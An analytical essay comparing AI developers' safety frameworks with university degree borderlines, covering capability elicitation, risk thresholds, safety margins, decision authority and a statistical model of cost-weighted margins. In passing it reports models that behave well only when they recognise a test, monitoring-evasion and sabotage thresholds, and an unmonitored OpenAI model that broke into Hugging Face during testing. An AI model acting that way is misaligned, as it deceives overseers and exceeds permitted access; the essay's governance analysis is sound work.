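Meta describes its testing in the most detail. It tests models without their safeguards, gives them suitable tools, and lets them keep working until their performance stops improving or they reach their maximum length of text. Staff read the records for failures that someone could easily fix. If Meta might release the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, it also trains the model in the dangerous subject to find out how capable it could become. OpenAI treats the result of any single attempt to draw out an ability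 as a lower bound on what the model can do.

Anthropic once required at least 1 per cent of the computing power to be spent on drawing out a model's abilities. In 2024 it replaced this minimum with a general duty to match the effort it expects from attackers, because it had found that specific methods soon went out of date. That year it also reviewed its first year of testing and found that some tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step, though it thought this was unlikely to have made any result seriously too low. A general duty is harder to evade on a technicality, but it is also harder to show that a company has broken it.

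The problem nearly disappears for one capability, speeding up AI research. Google does not expect any other group to put much more effort into this than it does itself, so an attacker is unlikely to get more out of the model than Google's own researchers do. Google can therefore use its own progress, as well as test scores, to assess whether its models are accelerating AI research.

### Reading unclear results

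Once the results are in, someone has to judge them as a whole. OpenAI describes this as a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", and Google accepts that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". Neither company gives weights to the different kinds of evidence, whereas the student's yearly averages were combined into 69 using a two-to-one weighting.

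Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, gives an example of such a judgement. It concludes that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment in a model's behaviour is "very unlikely" (a misaligned model pursues goals its developer did not intend). Anthropic supports this with four narrower claims, rating two "unlikely" and two "somewhat unlikely". If the four lines of evidence are independent, together they are much stronger than any one alone. But all four could fail for the same reason, for instance because the model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, and then together they would be little stronger than the best one. A reader could therefore accept every piece of evidence and still disagree with the overall rating.

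Outside reviewers disagreed about part of that report. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), they agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it "plausible" that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), part of the difficulty was that much of the confidential evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations" and researchers on both sides were unsure how to combine it.

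Even this case had a figure close to the threshold. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR used one of Anthropic's indicators to calculate that progress was 1.97 times as fast as before, against a threshold of 2. In Anthropic's example, that would mean 76-fold progress in a year instead of 81-fold. A university would either round 1.97 up or leave it. Here the indicator was one of several, so the argument was over how much weight to give it.

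How a company treats an unresolved case depends on where it has put the burden of proof. OpenAI reports that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. It offers this as an example of its caution and doesn't promise to do the same every time. Meta has a firmer rule for cyberattacks. If a model scores at least 75 per cent on the simple challenges, Meta treats it as high risk and won't release it until staff have finished the harder tests. In some of its tests for loss of control, Meta also treats a model as able to evade monitoring if the company cannot rule this out with reasonable confidence.

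Anthropic handles doubt differently from one threshold to another. Its threshold for misaligned models in high-stakes settings applies as soon as it is "plausible" that they could carry out serious sabotage, so an uncertain case can meet it. For automated research, Anthropic considers the threshold met if "we determine" that one of its conditions holds. An unresolved case therefore seems not to meet that threshold, which may explain how METR could find a crossing plausible while Anthropic did not report one.

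Google sets an alert threshold slightly below each of its main thresholds to warn staff that a model may reach the main one before the next round of testing. When a model reaches the alert threshold, staff and sometimes outside experts look more closely and prepare a response. If they conclude that the model is still a long way from the main threshold and the risk remains acceptable, the response may include moving the alert threshold. There is a fair case for moving a threshold that triggers too early, but Google would be changing the rule because of the result that triggered it, as if an exam board lowered a grade boundary because a student had scored 69.

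### Safeguards and the remaining risk

Until April 2026, Meta attached the instructions "Stop" and "Do not release" to its top two risk tiers. It now allows models in either tier to proceed if safeguards reduce the risk to the level of the lowest tier. The decision on a model over a threshold therefore often depends on whether its safeguards are good enough.

In an example from Meta, a model must refuse or respond safely to at least 80 per cent of the requests in a benchmark on biological weapons, or 40 per cent when testers use typical tricks to get around the safeguards. A model could pass while giving unsafe answers to 60 per cent of the requests that use those tricks. Meta may raise these figures for more dangerous models, and it won't release a high-risk model to the public without strong further evidence that its safeguards withstand attack. The percentages are therefore a minimum,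 and the release decision depends on what staff accept as strong evidence.

Google recommends a level of security against theft for each threshold, but a model may proceed with less if Google judges its security adequate on other grounds. For example, the security may match what other developers give similar models, or the benefits of openly releasing the weights may outweigh the risks. These exceptions are broad enough that the recommended level works as a starting point for discussion.

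Anthropic separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. It recommends that a developer whose model crosses a threshold make a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm has not become significantly more likely, but it does not commit to meeting that standard if other developers don't. It reasons that if one careful company stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would determine the pace of development. It does promise to delay a model that can automate AI research if it has a clear lead over its competitors, or if all its competitors at that capability level have strong safety measures that it has not yet matched. Both conditions require clear or strong evidence about other companies, which Anthropic expects it will often lack.

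Some risk will remain after any safeguard, and someone has to accept it. Google takes into account what other public models can already do. It reasons that if a competitor offers the same dangerous ability with weaker protections, its own release probably adds little risk. Anthropic calls this marginal risk analysis. Google therefore uses two baselines. For its thresholds, it compares a model's dangerous abilities with a world without generative AI, and for release, it compares the model's effect with that of models already on the market. Both comparisons are reasonable for their purposes, but if every developer relies on the second, the total risk can keep rising while no single release seems to add much. Anthropic partly guards against this by committing to say when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model seems to add little to existing risk.

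Companies also weigh benefits. Anthropic commits to explaining whether the benefits of its models justify the risks, and Google refers to "balancing safety with innovation". Meta considers it "impossible to eliminate subjectivity" from such comparisons. A board of examiners has no equivalent step, because it does not consider whether giving a particular student a first would do more good than harm. OpenAI records why it finds the remaining risk acceptable and which foreseeable changes could undermine that reasoning, which at least gives its staff something specific to check later.

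### Risk tiers under the EU code

A company that signs the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI agrees to take these steps in a set order. It first defines tiers for each serious risk, mainly by what a model can do. It then compares its model with those tiers and applies a safety margin, which should allow for abilities that testers failed to draw out, later improvements to the model, and safeguards that users get around. Next, it decides whether each risk and the overall risk are acceptable. If not, the company must reduce the risk before it goes ahead.

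Suppose the company with the biology test starts a tier at 50 per cent and chooses a margin of five points. It then has to act at 45, so its model, which scored 47, belongs in the tier and needs that tier's safeguards. A competitor with a margin of two points would act at 48 and leave the same model below the tier. The code doesn't set the tier or the size of the margin, but a company that has already published a margin of five points cannot quietly treat 47 as a pass.

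Signatories can meet these requirements largely with verbal descriptions rather than numbers. OpenAI calls its tiers for cyberattacks "measurable thresholds", yet the second tier covers automated attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" and does not define "reasonably" with a number. OpenAI does not quantify its safety margin either. Its example of a margin is treating a model as over a threshold when staff cannot rule that out. It has no settled tiers for harmful manipulation, such as influence operations. OpenAI thinks monitoring after release may deal with this risk better than testing beforehand. Relying on monitoring would leave little to compare with a tier before the release decision.

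### Who decides

| | If the result is unclear | Who advises | Who decides on release | Who else has a say |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Depends on the threshold | Its own experts, with comments from other staff | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The board and a separate trust, which must approve in one situation |
| OpenAI | Has treated the model as over the line | Safety Advisory Group | Company leadership | The board |
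| Google | Closer study once a model reaches an alert threshold | Internal experts, and outside ones as needed | An "appropriate governance function" | Escalation procedures, without details |
| Meta | High risk until harder tests are complete, for cyberattacks | Research and product teams, and other reviewers as needed | Chief AI Officer or Director of Alignment and Risk | The board oversees compliance |

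Anthropic describes its procedure most fully. Its specialists assess the risks and draft a report, and other staff look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then make the "ultimate determination". The officer is responsible for carrying out the policy and rules on what it means. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of the company's directors, normally learn of the decision afterwards. They must approve it in advance only if marginal risk analysis played "a major role". Anthropic doesn't specify who judges whether the role was major, or what happens if the chief executive and the officer disagree.

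At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of staff, makes recommendations. Under the April 2025 version of the company's Preparedness Framework, the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision, and the board can reverse it. For Europe, the directors of the company's Irish subsidiary also oversee how it manages these risks.

Meta names two people, but its account of their powers is inconsistent. One passage allows the Chief AI Officer "or" the Director of Alignment and Risk to approve a release, while another requires the Chief AI Officer's approval. The difference would matter if the director wanted to hold a model back and the director's superior, the Chief AI Officer, wanted to release it. Google doesn't identify its deciding body, so an outsider cannot tell whether the people who approve a release are independent of the people who built the model. By contrast, a student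 at Imperial or Glasgow can find out from published rules who decides her degree class and on what grounds.

All these arrangements leave senior managers free to be stricter than their framework requires. In April 2026 Anthropic added a sentence to its policy clarifying that it may pause development whenever it thinks that appropriate. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up.

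## Three positions on overriding a threshold

Anthropic's leaders can hold a model back even when the company's policy doesn't require it, and examiners at some UK universities can award a higher degree class than a student's average gives. People in both fields disagree about whether anyone should have this power. Some want a published rule to settle every case. Others trust experts to depart from the rule in either direction, and a few proposals would let people make a result stricter but not more lenient.

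The student with 69, whose final-year marks were all first-class except for a 60, and the model with 47 are good cases for testing these views. For simplicity, assume the model's biology test has 100 tasks. A developer would most want to argue that a result just over the threshold should count as below it, so suppose the company also has a second model that completed 52 tasks.

### Fixed rules

Grayson, a psychologist at Nottingham Trent University, makes the clearest argument against discretion in universities in *‘Discretion’ should have no place in determining degree classifications* (2021). The argument concerns boards that move some borderline students up but not others. If a board applies the same criteria to everyone, the university could have put those criteria in its regulations, and discretion is unnecessary. If it doesn't, students with identical records can leave with different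 degrees, which is unfair.

Grayson had spent three decades hearing the reasons boards give for moving a borderline student up a class. One is "exit velocity", the idea that a student who finishes strongly is leaving at the standard of the higher class. Another is long-term consistency, which favours a student who has worked close to the boundary throughout. Together, these can justify moving up almost anyone in the borderline zone, because boards can credit either improvement or steadiness. Some boards also consider attendance. Grayson asks why, if attendance matters, the university doesn't tell students at the outset how much will earn them the higher class.

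He is not persuaded by appeals to hardship or local circumstances either. He thinks universities should deal with hardship by helping students produce their best work, and he suspects that local circumstances are an excuse for existing habits. A reader who commented on the article warned that if a board's minutes showed it had used criteria students had never seen, an appeal would presumably succeed and might invalidate all the board's decisions.

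On this view, nobody needs to discuss the student's 60. If her university's published rule gives a first to borderline students with enough first-class credits, she gets a first, and otherwise she gets an upper second. Grayson's argument is compatible with either result, provided she could have read the rule beforehand and it treats everyone with her marks alike.

In AI governance, the argument is about what a company will do when it has a finished product and a rival about to launch, not about fairness to the model. A threshold set before anyone knows which model it will affect gives staff who want to stop a release something to cite. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) describes such thresholds as one of the only mechanisms that might make companies willing to refuse a release. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, makes a milder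 version of the point in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), which says that decisions about safety measures "may become more ad hoc" without thresholds set in advance.

Ayobami (2025), in *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, wants governments to impose the thresholds, because if each company defines its own, one may pause a model while another releases a very similar one. He would replace phrases such as "significant uplift" with lists of things a model can do. For example, a model would reach the third of four levels for autonomy if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, or if a research team using it worked more than twice as fast as unassisted teams. He would also fix the actions for each level in advance, because he thinks a promise to pause "if necessary" commits a company to very little.

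Holden Karnofsky helped devise this kind of policy in 2023 and later led the rewriting of Anthropic's. Although he has since argued for loosening public commitments, his account offers some evidence that they change what companies do. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) believes that the old version got the company to build stronger defences against jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into answering dangerous requests) than it otherwise would have. The work needed help from many departments with other priorities, and the policy gave them a shared goal. But he thinks most of the effect came from declaring the goal publicly, with leadership behind it, and less from the threat that the company would have to stop training models. If he is right, a company could keep much of the benefit without a binding threshold.

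A supporter of fixed rules would put the model with 47 in the lower tier and the model with 52 in the higher one, without asking again whether the tasks were fair. If the company had published a safety margin of five points, both would go in the higher tier. But someone still has to produce the 47, and a strict rule puts pressure on the people who do. Karnofsky recalls "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", because under the old policy a model that crossed the next thresholds would have forced Anthropic to slow down or pause. He doesn't think the company made any unreasonable calls. Even so, a rule that nobody may override can leave plenty of discretion to the people who establish the facts.

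### Expert discretion

Another reader found Grayson's article depressing and replied that much of life "may not be reduced purely to numbers". A better argument for this view is that the student's 69 is itself a summary of expert judgements that are not very exact. An extra mark and a half on each of her final-year modules would have raised her average to 70. Examiners who can read her work have more information than the formula uses, and they may see that the 60 came from an unusual module or an unusually severe marker. Universities UK would still rather improve the marking than adjust the result.

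Some arguments for discretion actually support a different rule. One of Grayson's readers had a sister who was writing first-class essays by her final year but missed a first because of a slow start. The reader pointed out that nobody would hold it against a grade 8 violinist that she was at grade 5 a year earlier. That is a fair reason to base the degree on the final year alone, but a university can do that for everyone by changing how much each year counts.

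The case for judgement is stronger in AI, because the tests have become much less useful. When Anthropic explained its February 2026 revision, it reported that preset capability levels had turned out "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could not argue strongly that the risk was either low or high. Anthropic then supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish.

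A clear threshold can also require the wrong thing. Anthropic's first policy called for tests every three months. In 2024 the company disclosed that it had finished one round three days late because staff were still improving their methods for drawing out the models' abilities, and it thought the delay had made the tests better. That seems a sensible breach of the rule. But Anthropic then extended the interval to six months, and a supporter of fixed rules might point out that a small breach had led to a much looser rule.

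Karnofsky argues that a binding commitment helps only if the people who wrote it predicted the future well. If they didn't, it can keep safety staff busy with work that no longer matters, tempt people to satisfy its wording and ignore its purpose, and turn colleagues against safety measures in general. He wants it to be hard "to change good policies for bad reasons", but not hard to change every policy. He concedes that flexibility to do the right thing comes with "flexibility to do nothing".

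Critics worry about that last possibility. The blogger thezvi complains in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company has given up hard commitments for "reasonable-to-us arguments" and changed some requirements when they became inconvenient. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research institute GovAI, think that dropping the commitment to pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a public promise would have drawn scrutiny, and a report that admits a high risk but defends the release will probably draw less.

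Williams and Freund nevertheless came to prefer the revision, partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause. The company could have kept its promise and fallen behind, or formally kept it while using an escape clause that allowed weaker safeguards if competitors had none. Using the clause would have rewarded it for arguing that its own models added little risk. They thought it better to drop the promise openly. This defence is reasonable, but it shows only that an honest judgement is better than a rule the company wouldn't have followed.

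Experts who are free to use their own judgement would want to know why each model got its score. Suppose staff read the records and find that the model with 47 failed four tasks because a software tool crashed. It could probably have completed 51, so they would move it to the higher tier. Suppose they also find that the model with 52 had probably memorised three of its answers from a website. Its real score is nearer 49, so they would move it down. Both corrections are good, and an expert who made only one would seem biased.

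### Overrides only toward caution

Someone who allows only cautious overrides would accept the correction for the crashed tool and refuse the one for the memorised answers. This looks inconsistent if both findings are equally well supported. Defenders of the position can reply that a developer won't look equally hard for both kinds of error. A team that hopes to release its model has a strong reason to search for memorised answers when the score is too high, but much less reason to search for crashed tools when the score is low. Even if each correction is sound, the corrections as a whole would then favour release.

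The argument for a safety margin supports the same conclusion, since attackers may get more out of a model than testers did. Newman and colleagues recommend margins wide enough to cover such uncertainties. They also want companies to be ready to refuse a release when a model "approaches" an intolerable threshold, even if no one has shown that the model crossed it.

Few people state this position in full. Its clearest outline may be in Ayobami's proposal for fixed rules. His framework would apply automatically to companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Between 10^24 and 10^26, regulators could decide case by case to include a company, for instance because its model showed signs of planning on its own. He compares this with American banking, where the Federal Reserve can impose stricter requirements on selected banks with assets of $100 billion to $250 billion.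 In both examples, officials use their judgement to add obligations. Ayobami would never leave a decision to abandon important safeguards "to the discretion of competing labs".

Developers sometimes use their judgement in this direction already. In August 2026 OpenAI slowed work on its model Astra because it could not rule out that Astra had reached the highest threshold for cyberattacks that the company had set in advance. In November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, though not in response to a preset threshold. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted to hold itself to a higher standard. Neither company has promised never to override a threshold in the other direction.

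The position is hard to like when applied literally to degrees. The student with 69 would stay in the upper second class, and a board could refuse a first to someone with 70.3 whose project was weak. Glasgow's old rule about a single D gave boards a limited power of this kind. British universities usually do the opposite, which one of Grayson's readers called grade inflation. Perhaps the principle behind cautious overrides is to guard against the worse mistake, which for a student may be a class that is too low. That principle would then support leniency towards the student and strictness towards the model.

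| | Student with 69 | Model with 47, after a tool crashed on four tasks | Model with 52, after it memorised three answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Whatever the published rule gives | Lower tier, unless a published margin covers it | Higher tier |
| Expert discretion | First, if examiners find the 60 unrepresentative | Higher tier | Lower tier |
| Cautious overrides only | Upper second | Higher tier | Higher tier |

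The main objection to a one-way rule is that it may eventually put every model in the high-risk tier. Suppose five reviewers can each move a model up, nobody can move it back down, and each reviewer wrongly moves up a safe model one time in ten. If they err independently, a safe model has a 41 per cent chance of ending up in the higher tier. If the five decided by majority vote, the chance would be under 1 per cent. Under the one-way rule, a single reviewer's false alarm is enough to move a model up, so adding reviewers makes the problem worse.

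Saturated tests have the same effect even when reviewers make no mistakes. If a company treats an unclear result as a crossing, and its quick tests can no longer clear any strong model, every strong model counts as crossing the threshold and the tier no longer shows which models are more dangerous. Anthropic has already had a version of this problem. It added stronger safeguards as a precaution when its results were unclear, but found that its uncertainty made "a weak external case" for other companies and governments to act. Karnofsky feared that if the company slowed down alone on such evidence, people would mostly see it as "crying wolf".

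How much this matters depends on what the tier requires. If it requires filters that most strong models ought to have anyway, little is lost when they are all placed in it, and Anthropic found the safeguards for its own tier manageable. If it requires a halt, a false alarm causes a large loss. A developer can also keep some of the information that a single "high risk" label would hide by recording whether it knows a model has crossed a threshold or merely can't rule it out. OpenAI did this with Astra, reporting in August that the model might have reached the threshold and then, after more tests, announcing in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that it had.

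### Reasons that nobody could list in advance

Grayson's dilemma assumes that a university can write down any criterion it applies consistently. Boards can foresee the reasons they usually give, which Grayson had been hearing for thirty years, although the assumption is open to the objection that other relevant facts come as a surprise. Five good results and one poor one must also be among the most familiar patterns an examiner sees, and a university that thinks such a student deserves a first can easily say so in its regulations. Crashed tools and memorised answers are foreseeable too, so a developer could publish a rule that it will rerun any task on which a tool fails and drop any question whose answer is online, whether this raises or lowers the score.

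In a harder case, a board might learn after the marks are in that one exam contained a question nobody could answer, and that the strongest students wasted the most time on it. No regulation covers this, but the board can still decide what to do, apply its decision to everyone who sat the exam, and write down why. It would then be treating like cases alike under a criterion it didn't have the day before. Grayson's dilemma leaves out this possibility, although he could still object that students had no chance to know the criterion in advance.

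He could also reasonably say that the fault in the example is in the exam, so the university should correct the exam marks for everyone and then use the formula to set each student's class, without any override at the boundary. This would probably resolve most problems with degrees, because a university can nearly always trace the problem to a particular piece of work and compare the student with others who did the same work.

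It is much less help with AI models. A company assesses only a few important models a year, and each can do things the last one couldn't. When Anthropic wrote its first policy in 2023, its models were essentially chat programs, but by 2026 they could operate computers and carry out long tasks on their own. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI decided in August to rewrite its framework, most of which dated from December 2023, because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building. During a test, one of OpenAI's unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

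Unsystematic judgement also does a different kind of harm here, though not to the model, which suffers no injustice if a company treats it more strictly than a similar one. Outsiders can't tell whether the company has discovered a new and relevant fact or found an excuse, and they have few similar decisions to compare.

The Hugging Face incident was a failure of expert judgement about a particular model. OpenAI was not monitoring the model, and Pachocki explained that the company had underestimated what it could do. The old framework didn't fit the new danger, which seems to support expert discretion, but under a blunt rule that staff must monitor every model in testing, someone would at least have been watching. OpenAI has since made its new monitoring compulsory for certain training of its more capable models, although it adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing needed. A broad rule can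 therefore cover events that the people who wrote it never imagined, provided they are willing to spend resources on it in many cases where nothing goes wrong.

So the reply to Grayson succeeds only in part. It justifies letting people act on facts the rules don't cover, and requiring them to treat similar cases alike and add the new criterion to the rules afterwards. But most boards of examiners have used their discretion on familiar facts, which the reply doesn't justify. Even Ayobami's detailed lists leave room for the unforeseen, since a model also reaches a level if it can do an unlisted task "of equal complexity or safety consequence", and someone will have to judge what counts as equal.

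### The facts in dispute

People who agree on all of this can still disagree about overrides because they expect different results from giving someone the power to make them.

They disagree about which error does more damage. If a model in too low a tier could help someone kill thousands of people, a few weeks' delay is minor by comparison. But Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He rejects a general halt to AI development partly because he fears that authoritarian states would get ahead. For degrees, the choice is between denying one student a first she deserved and making everyone else's first worth slightly less. Weighing these harms depends partly on values, but also on how often each happens and how bad it is, which are factual questions.

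Discretion improves on a rule only if experts can recognise real exceptions and depart from the rule mostly when it is wrong. OpenAI's record in the summer of 2026 includes one success, its early suspicion about Astra, and one failure, the model it didn't monitor, but two cases prove very little. Universities have far more cases but no independent way to find out which degree class a borderline student deserved, so a researcher would have to use indirect evidence, such as how the student did afterwards.

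Even a skilled judge may give way to pressure. An examiner could be excellent at spotting first-class work and still find more of it when her department wants better results. Karnofsky felt the pressure at Anthropic and believes the company's decisions were reasonable anyway. He may be right, but people whose judgement had shifted slightly would probably believe the same. The pattern of many decisions is better evidence than anyone's impression of their own judgement, especially if nearly all the overrides favour the people making them.

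Outside checks might limit that pressure. Williams and Freund warned in early 2026 that Anthropic would be "grading its own homework", because it set its own safety goals, judged its own progress and chose what to leave out of its published reports. In April the company gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an outside review of those reports, and by November it had begun working with external evaluators inside the company. Expert discretion is much safer if such checks work. If they don't, the case for fixed rules, or for allowing only cautious overrides, is stronger. But both of those options need checks too, since a company that can't relax its threshold can still test its model less thoroughly.

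## Which way overrides should run when tests are noisy and errors cost different amounts

The main argument for a borderline zone, which favours the student, is that marking is inexact. Inexact testing is also a main reason for a safety margin, which restricts the AI model. A simple statistical model of measurement error helps to explain how the same kind of doubt can lead to opposite advice. Its numbers are illustrative and don't come from any university or developer.

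### Marking error on both sides of a boundary

Suppose each student has a true standard, meaning the average she would get if many equally good examiners marked many equally fair sets of papers. Suppose also that true standards follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a mean of 65 and a standard deviation of 6, so about two-thirds of students lie between 59 and 71. Marking error adds or subtracts a random amount that averages zero and has a standard deviation of 2. Squaring the standard deviations gives variances of 36 and 4, so measured averages have a variance of 40 and a standard deviation of about 6.3.

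The student with a measured 69 could be a 70 who was unlucky or a 68 who was lucky. Marking errors of plus one and minus one are equally common, but more students have a true standard of 68 than of 70, because 68 is nearer the middle of the curve. So she was more likely lucky than unlucky. Statisticians call the result regression toward the mean. *Regression Toward the Mean* illustrates it with a test on which 750 is a very high score. Few people can score 750 despite bad luck, so people who score 750 were probably lucky, and on average they will score lower next time.

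Brennan and Lee (2022), in *Correcting for Bias*, give the usual correction, known as Kelley's formula:

- estimated standard = (1 − reliability) × group mean + reliability × measured mark

*Classical Test Theory and the Measurement of Reliability* explains that reliability is the variance of the true standards divided by the variance of the measured marks. Here it is 36 ÷ 40, or 0.9, so the student's estimated standard is 0.1 × 65 + 0.9 × 69 = 68.6. The standard deviation of her true standard around that estimate is √(36 × 4 ÷ 40), or about 1.9. The boundary of 70 is 1.4 marks above her estimate, which is 0.74 standard deviations. Assuming a normal distribution, she has about a 23 per cent chance of a true standard of 70 or more.

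A student with a measured 71 has an estimated standard of 70.4, which is 0.21 standard deviations above the boundary, and about a 42 per cent chance of a true standard below 70. Inexact marking is therefore a better reason to move this student down than to move the student with 69 up. British universities nearly always move students only up, which marking error alone cannot justify.

The same thing happens across a year group of 1,000 students. About 103 have a measured average between 68 and 70, and about 24 of them have a first-class true standard. About 80 have a measured average between 70 and 72, and about 34 of them have a true standard below first class. At Universities UK workshops in 2020, some staff worried that borderline rules help students who are near the higher class but not working at it. In this model, about 79 of the 103 students just below the boundary fit that description.

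Elevating students also increases the share with firsts. About 21.5 per cent of students reach 70, already slightly more than the 20.2 per cent whose true standard is that high, because error spreads the marks out. If the university elevates half of those between 68 and 70, the share rises to about 26.6 per cent. Even if the examiners found all 24 deserving students, more than half of the roughly 51 they moved up would not deserve it. If the university also moved down half of the students between 70 and 72, the share would be 22.6 per cent.

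The upper-second boundary of 60 is below the mean, so regression to the mean raises the estimate of a student's true standard there instead of lowering it. A student with a measured 59 has a 42 per cent chance of a true standard of 60 or more. That chance reaches one half at a mark of 59.4, very close to the 59.5 that many universities already round up. At the first-class boundary, the equivalent mark is 70.6. The model therefore gives some support to rounding up to an upper second, but none to rounding up to a first.

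One objection to estimating a student's standard partly from other students' marks is that the estimates can be wrong on average. If her true standard were 72, her corrected estimates would average 71.3 however many times the university examined her. Brennan (2022), in *Regressed Score Estimates*, shows that this kind of estimate has "fundamental inconsistencies" with some assumptions of classical test theory, which treats each mark as a true score plus error. Someone who rejects the correction can assume that every true standard was equally likely before the exam was marked. The student with 69 then has a 31 per cent chance of being in too low a class, and the student with 71 has the same chance of being in too high a one. That still gives no reason to move students in only one direction.

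A standard deviation of 2 on the final average is probably high, since it would require independent errors of more than six marks on each of the student's twelve modules. Halving it to 1 lowers the chances from 23 and 42 per cent to 13 and 20 per cent, but the 71 is still more likely to be a mistake.

Some arguments for elevation are better than marking error. For instance, bad luck may affect marks more than good luck does. A disastrous exam can lower a student's module mark by 30, while few British examiners give marks high enough to raise it by as much. But this asymmetry lowers the averages of students with 66 as well as those with 69, so a university that accepts the argument should change the main formula, perhaps by using a median for everyone.

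A board may also have evidence that the average leaves out. To raise the student's chance from 23 per cent to 50 per cent, this evidence would have to be about 3.3 times as likely to come from a student with a first-class standard as from one without. An outstanding dissertation that several examiners had read independently might be strong enough if the average gave it little weight. A count of her first-class credits usually won't be, because it uses the same marks that produced the 69.

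### Unequal costs

These calculations treat every mistake as equally bad. Hambleton and Novick showed in *Toward an Integration of Theory and Method for Criterion-Referenced Tests* (1972) how a decision about a student changes when one mistake is worse than the other. A teacher has to decide whether a student has mastered a skill and can move on. Moving on a student who hasn't mastered it counts as a loss of 8 units, and holding back one who has counts as a loss of 1. If the student has an 85 per cent chance of having mastered the skill, the expected loss is 8 × 0.15 = 1.2 for moving on and 1 × 0.85 = 0.85 for holding back. The teacher should hold the student back, even though the student has probably mastered the skill, unless the chance of mastery is above about 89 per cent. Only the ratio of the losses matters, so the teacher only has to judge how many times worse one mistake is than the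 other.

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) states the general principle that a program sorting cases into categories should choose the category with the lowest expected cost. For an AI model near a danger threshold, let p be the chance that it is really over the threshold, and let r be the cost of missing a dangerous model divided by the cost of a false alarm. If a false alarm costs 1, treating the model as under the threshold has an expected cost of p × r, and treating it as over has an expected cost of 1 − p. The developer should treat it as over when p × r is larger than 1 − p, or equivalently when p is more than 1 ÷ (1 + r).

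If missing a dangerous model is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should act once the probability that a model is dangerous reaches 1 ÷ 20, or 5 per cent. With the same distributions as in the student example, but with models in place of students and 70 as the danger threshold, the remaining uncertainty about a model's level has a standard deviation of 1.9 points. A normal distribution has 5 per cent of its cases more than 1.645 standard deviations above its mean, so the developer should act once the model's estimated level rises to about 3.1 points below the threshold. This safety margin depends on both how much worse a miss is than a false alarm and how noisy the tests are.

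| Cost ratio r | Act if the chance of being over exceeds | Margin below the threshold, in estimated level | Measured score at which to act | Share of models affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 | 70.6 | 19% |
| 3 | 25% | 1.3 | 69.1 | 26% |
| 9 | 10% | 2.4 | 67.9 | 33% |
| 19 | 5% | 3.1 | 67.1 | 37% |
| 99 | 1% | 4.4 | 65.7 | 46% |
| 999 | 0.1% | 5.9 | 64.0 | 56% |

Only about 20 per cent of the models in this example are really over the threshold, so caution has a price. At r = 999 the developer restricts more than half of its models. But the margin grows slowly. Raising r from 19 to 999 adds less than three points, so people who disagree widely about how bad a catastrophe would be could still choose fairly similar margins. (This depends on the normal distribution, in which very large errors are extremely rare. If a test sometimes misses by ten points, the margins for high cost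 ratios should be much wider.)

More accurate tests narrow the margin without increasing risk. At r = 19, the margin is 3.1 points when the standard deviation of the error is 2, but it would be 5.5 points if the standard deviation were 4. A developer that dislikes wide margins therefore has a reason to pay for more accurate tests.

A company's safety margin implies how much worse it considers a missed danger than a false alarm. Take the model that completed 47 of 100 biology tasks, and suppose that the tasks are independent samples of the ability being tested and that the company has no other information about the model. Chance alone then gives the score a standard deviation of about five points, so there is roughly a 27 per cent chance that the model could complete half or more of all such tasks. A company that considers a missed danger 19 times as bad as a false alarm (r = 19) should act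 at about 42. The five-point margin in the earlier example, which meant acting at 45, implies a ratio of only a little more than five. The EU code calls for a margin but lets developers choose its size. If a developer published its value of r, outsiders could check whether its margin matched.

The same rule can justify leniency toward students. A student with a mark of 69 has a 23 per cent chance of being of first-class standard, so examiners should give her a first if wrongly withholding one is at least 3.3 times as bad as wrongly awarding one. For a student with 68, it would have to be about 7.9 times as bad. Some examiners might accept the ratio of 3.3, since one graduate bears all the harm of a class that is too low. But the argument then applies to everyone with 69, so it supports lowering the boundary for all students rather than having a zone in which the university raises the class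 of only some.

The rule assumes that missing a model slightly over the threshold is as harmful as missing one far over it. In *Decision models for use with criterion-referenced tests*, van der Linden worked out the best cut-offs under other assumptions, including one in which the harm from a mistake grows linearly with the person's distance from the threshold. That assumption would reduce the margin at r = 19 from 3.1 points to about 2.2, because most of the dangerous models a developer misses are only just over the threshold. Harm from AI might instead rise more steeply with ability, which would widen the margin again.

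### Estimating the cost ratio

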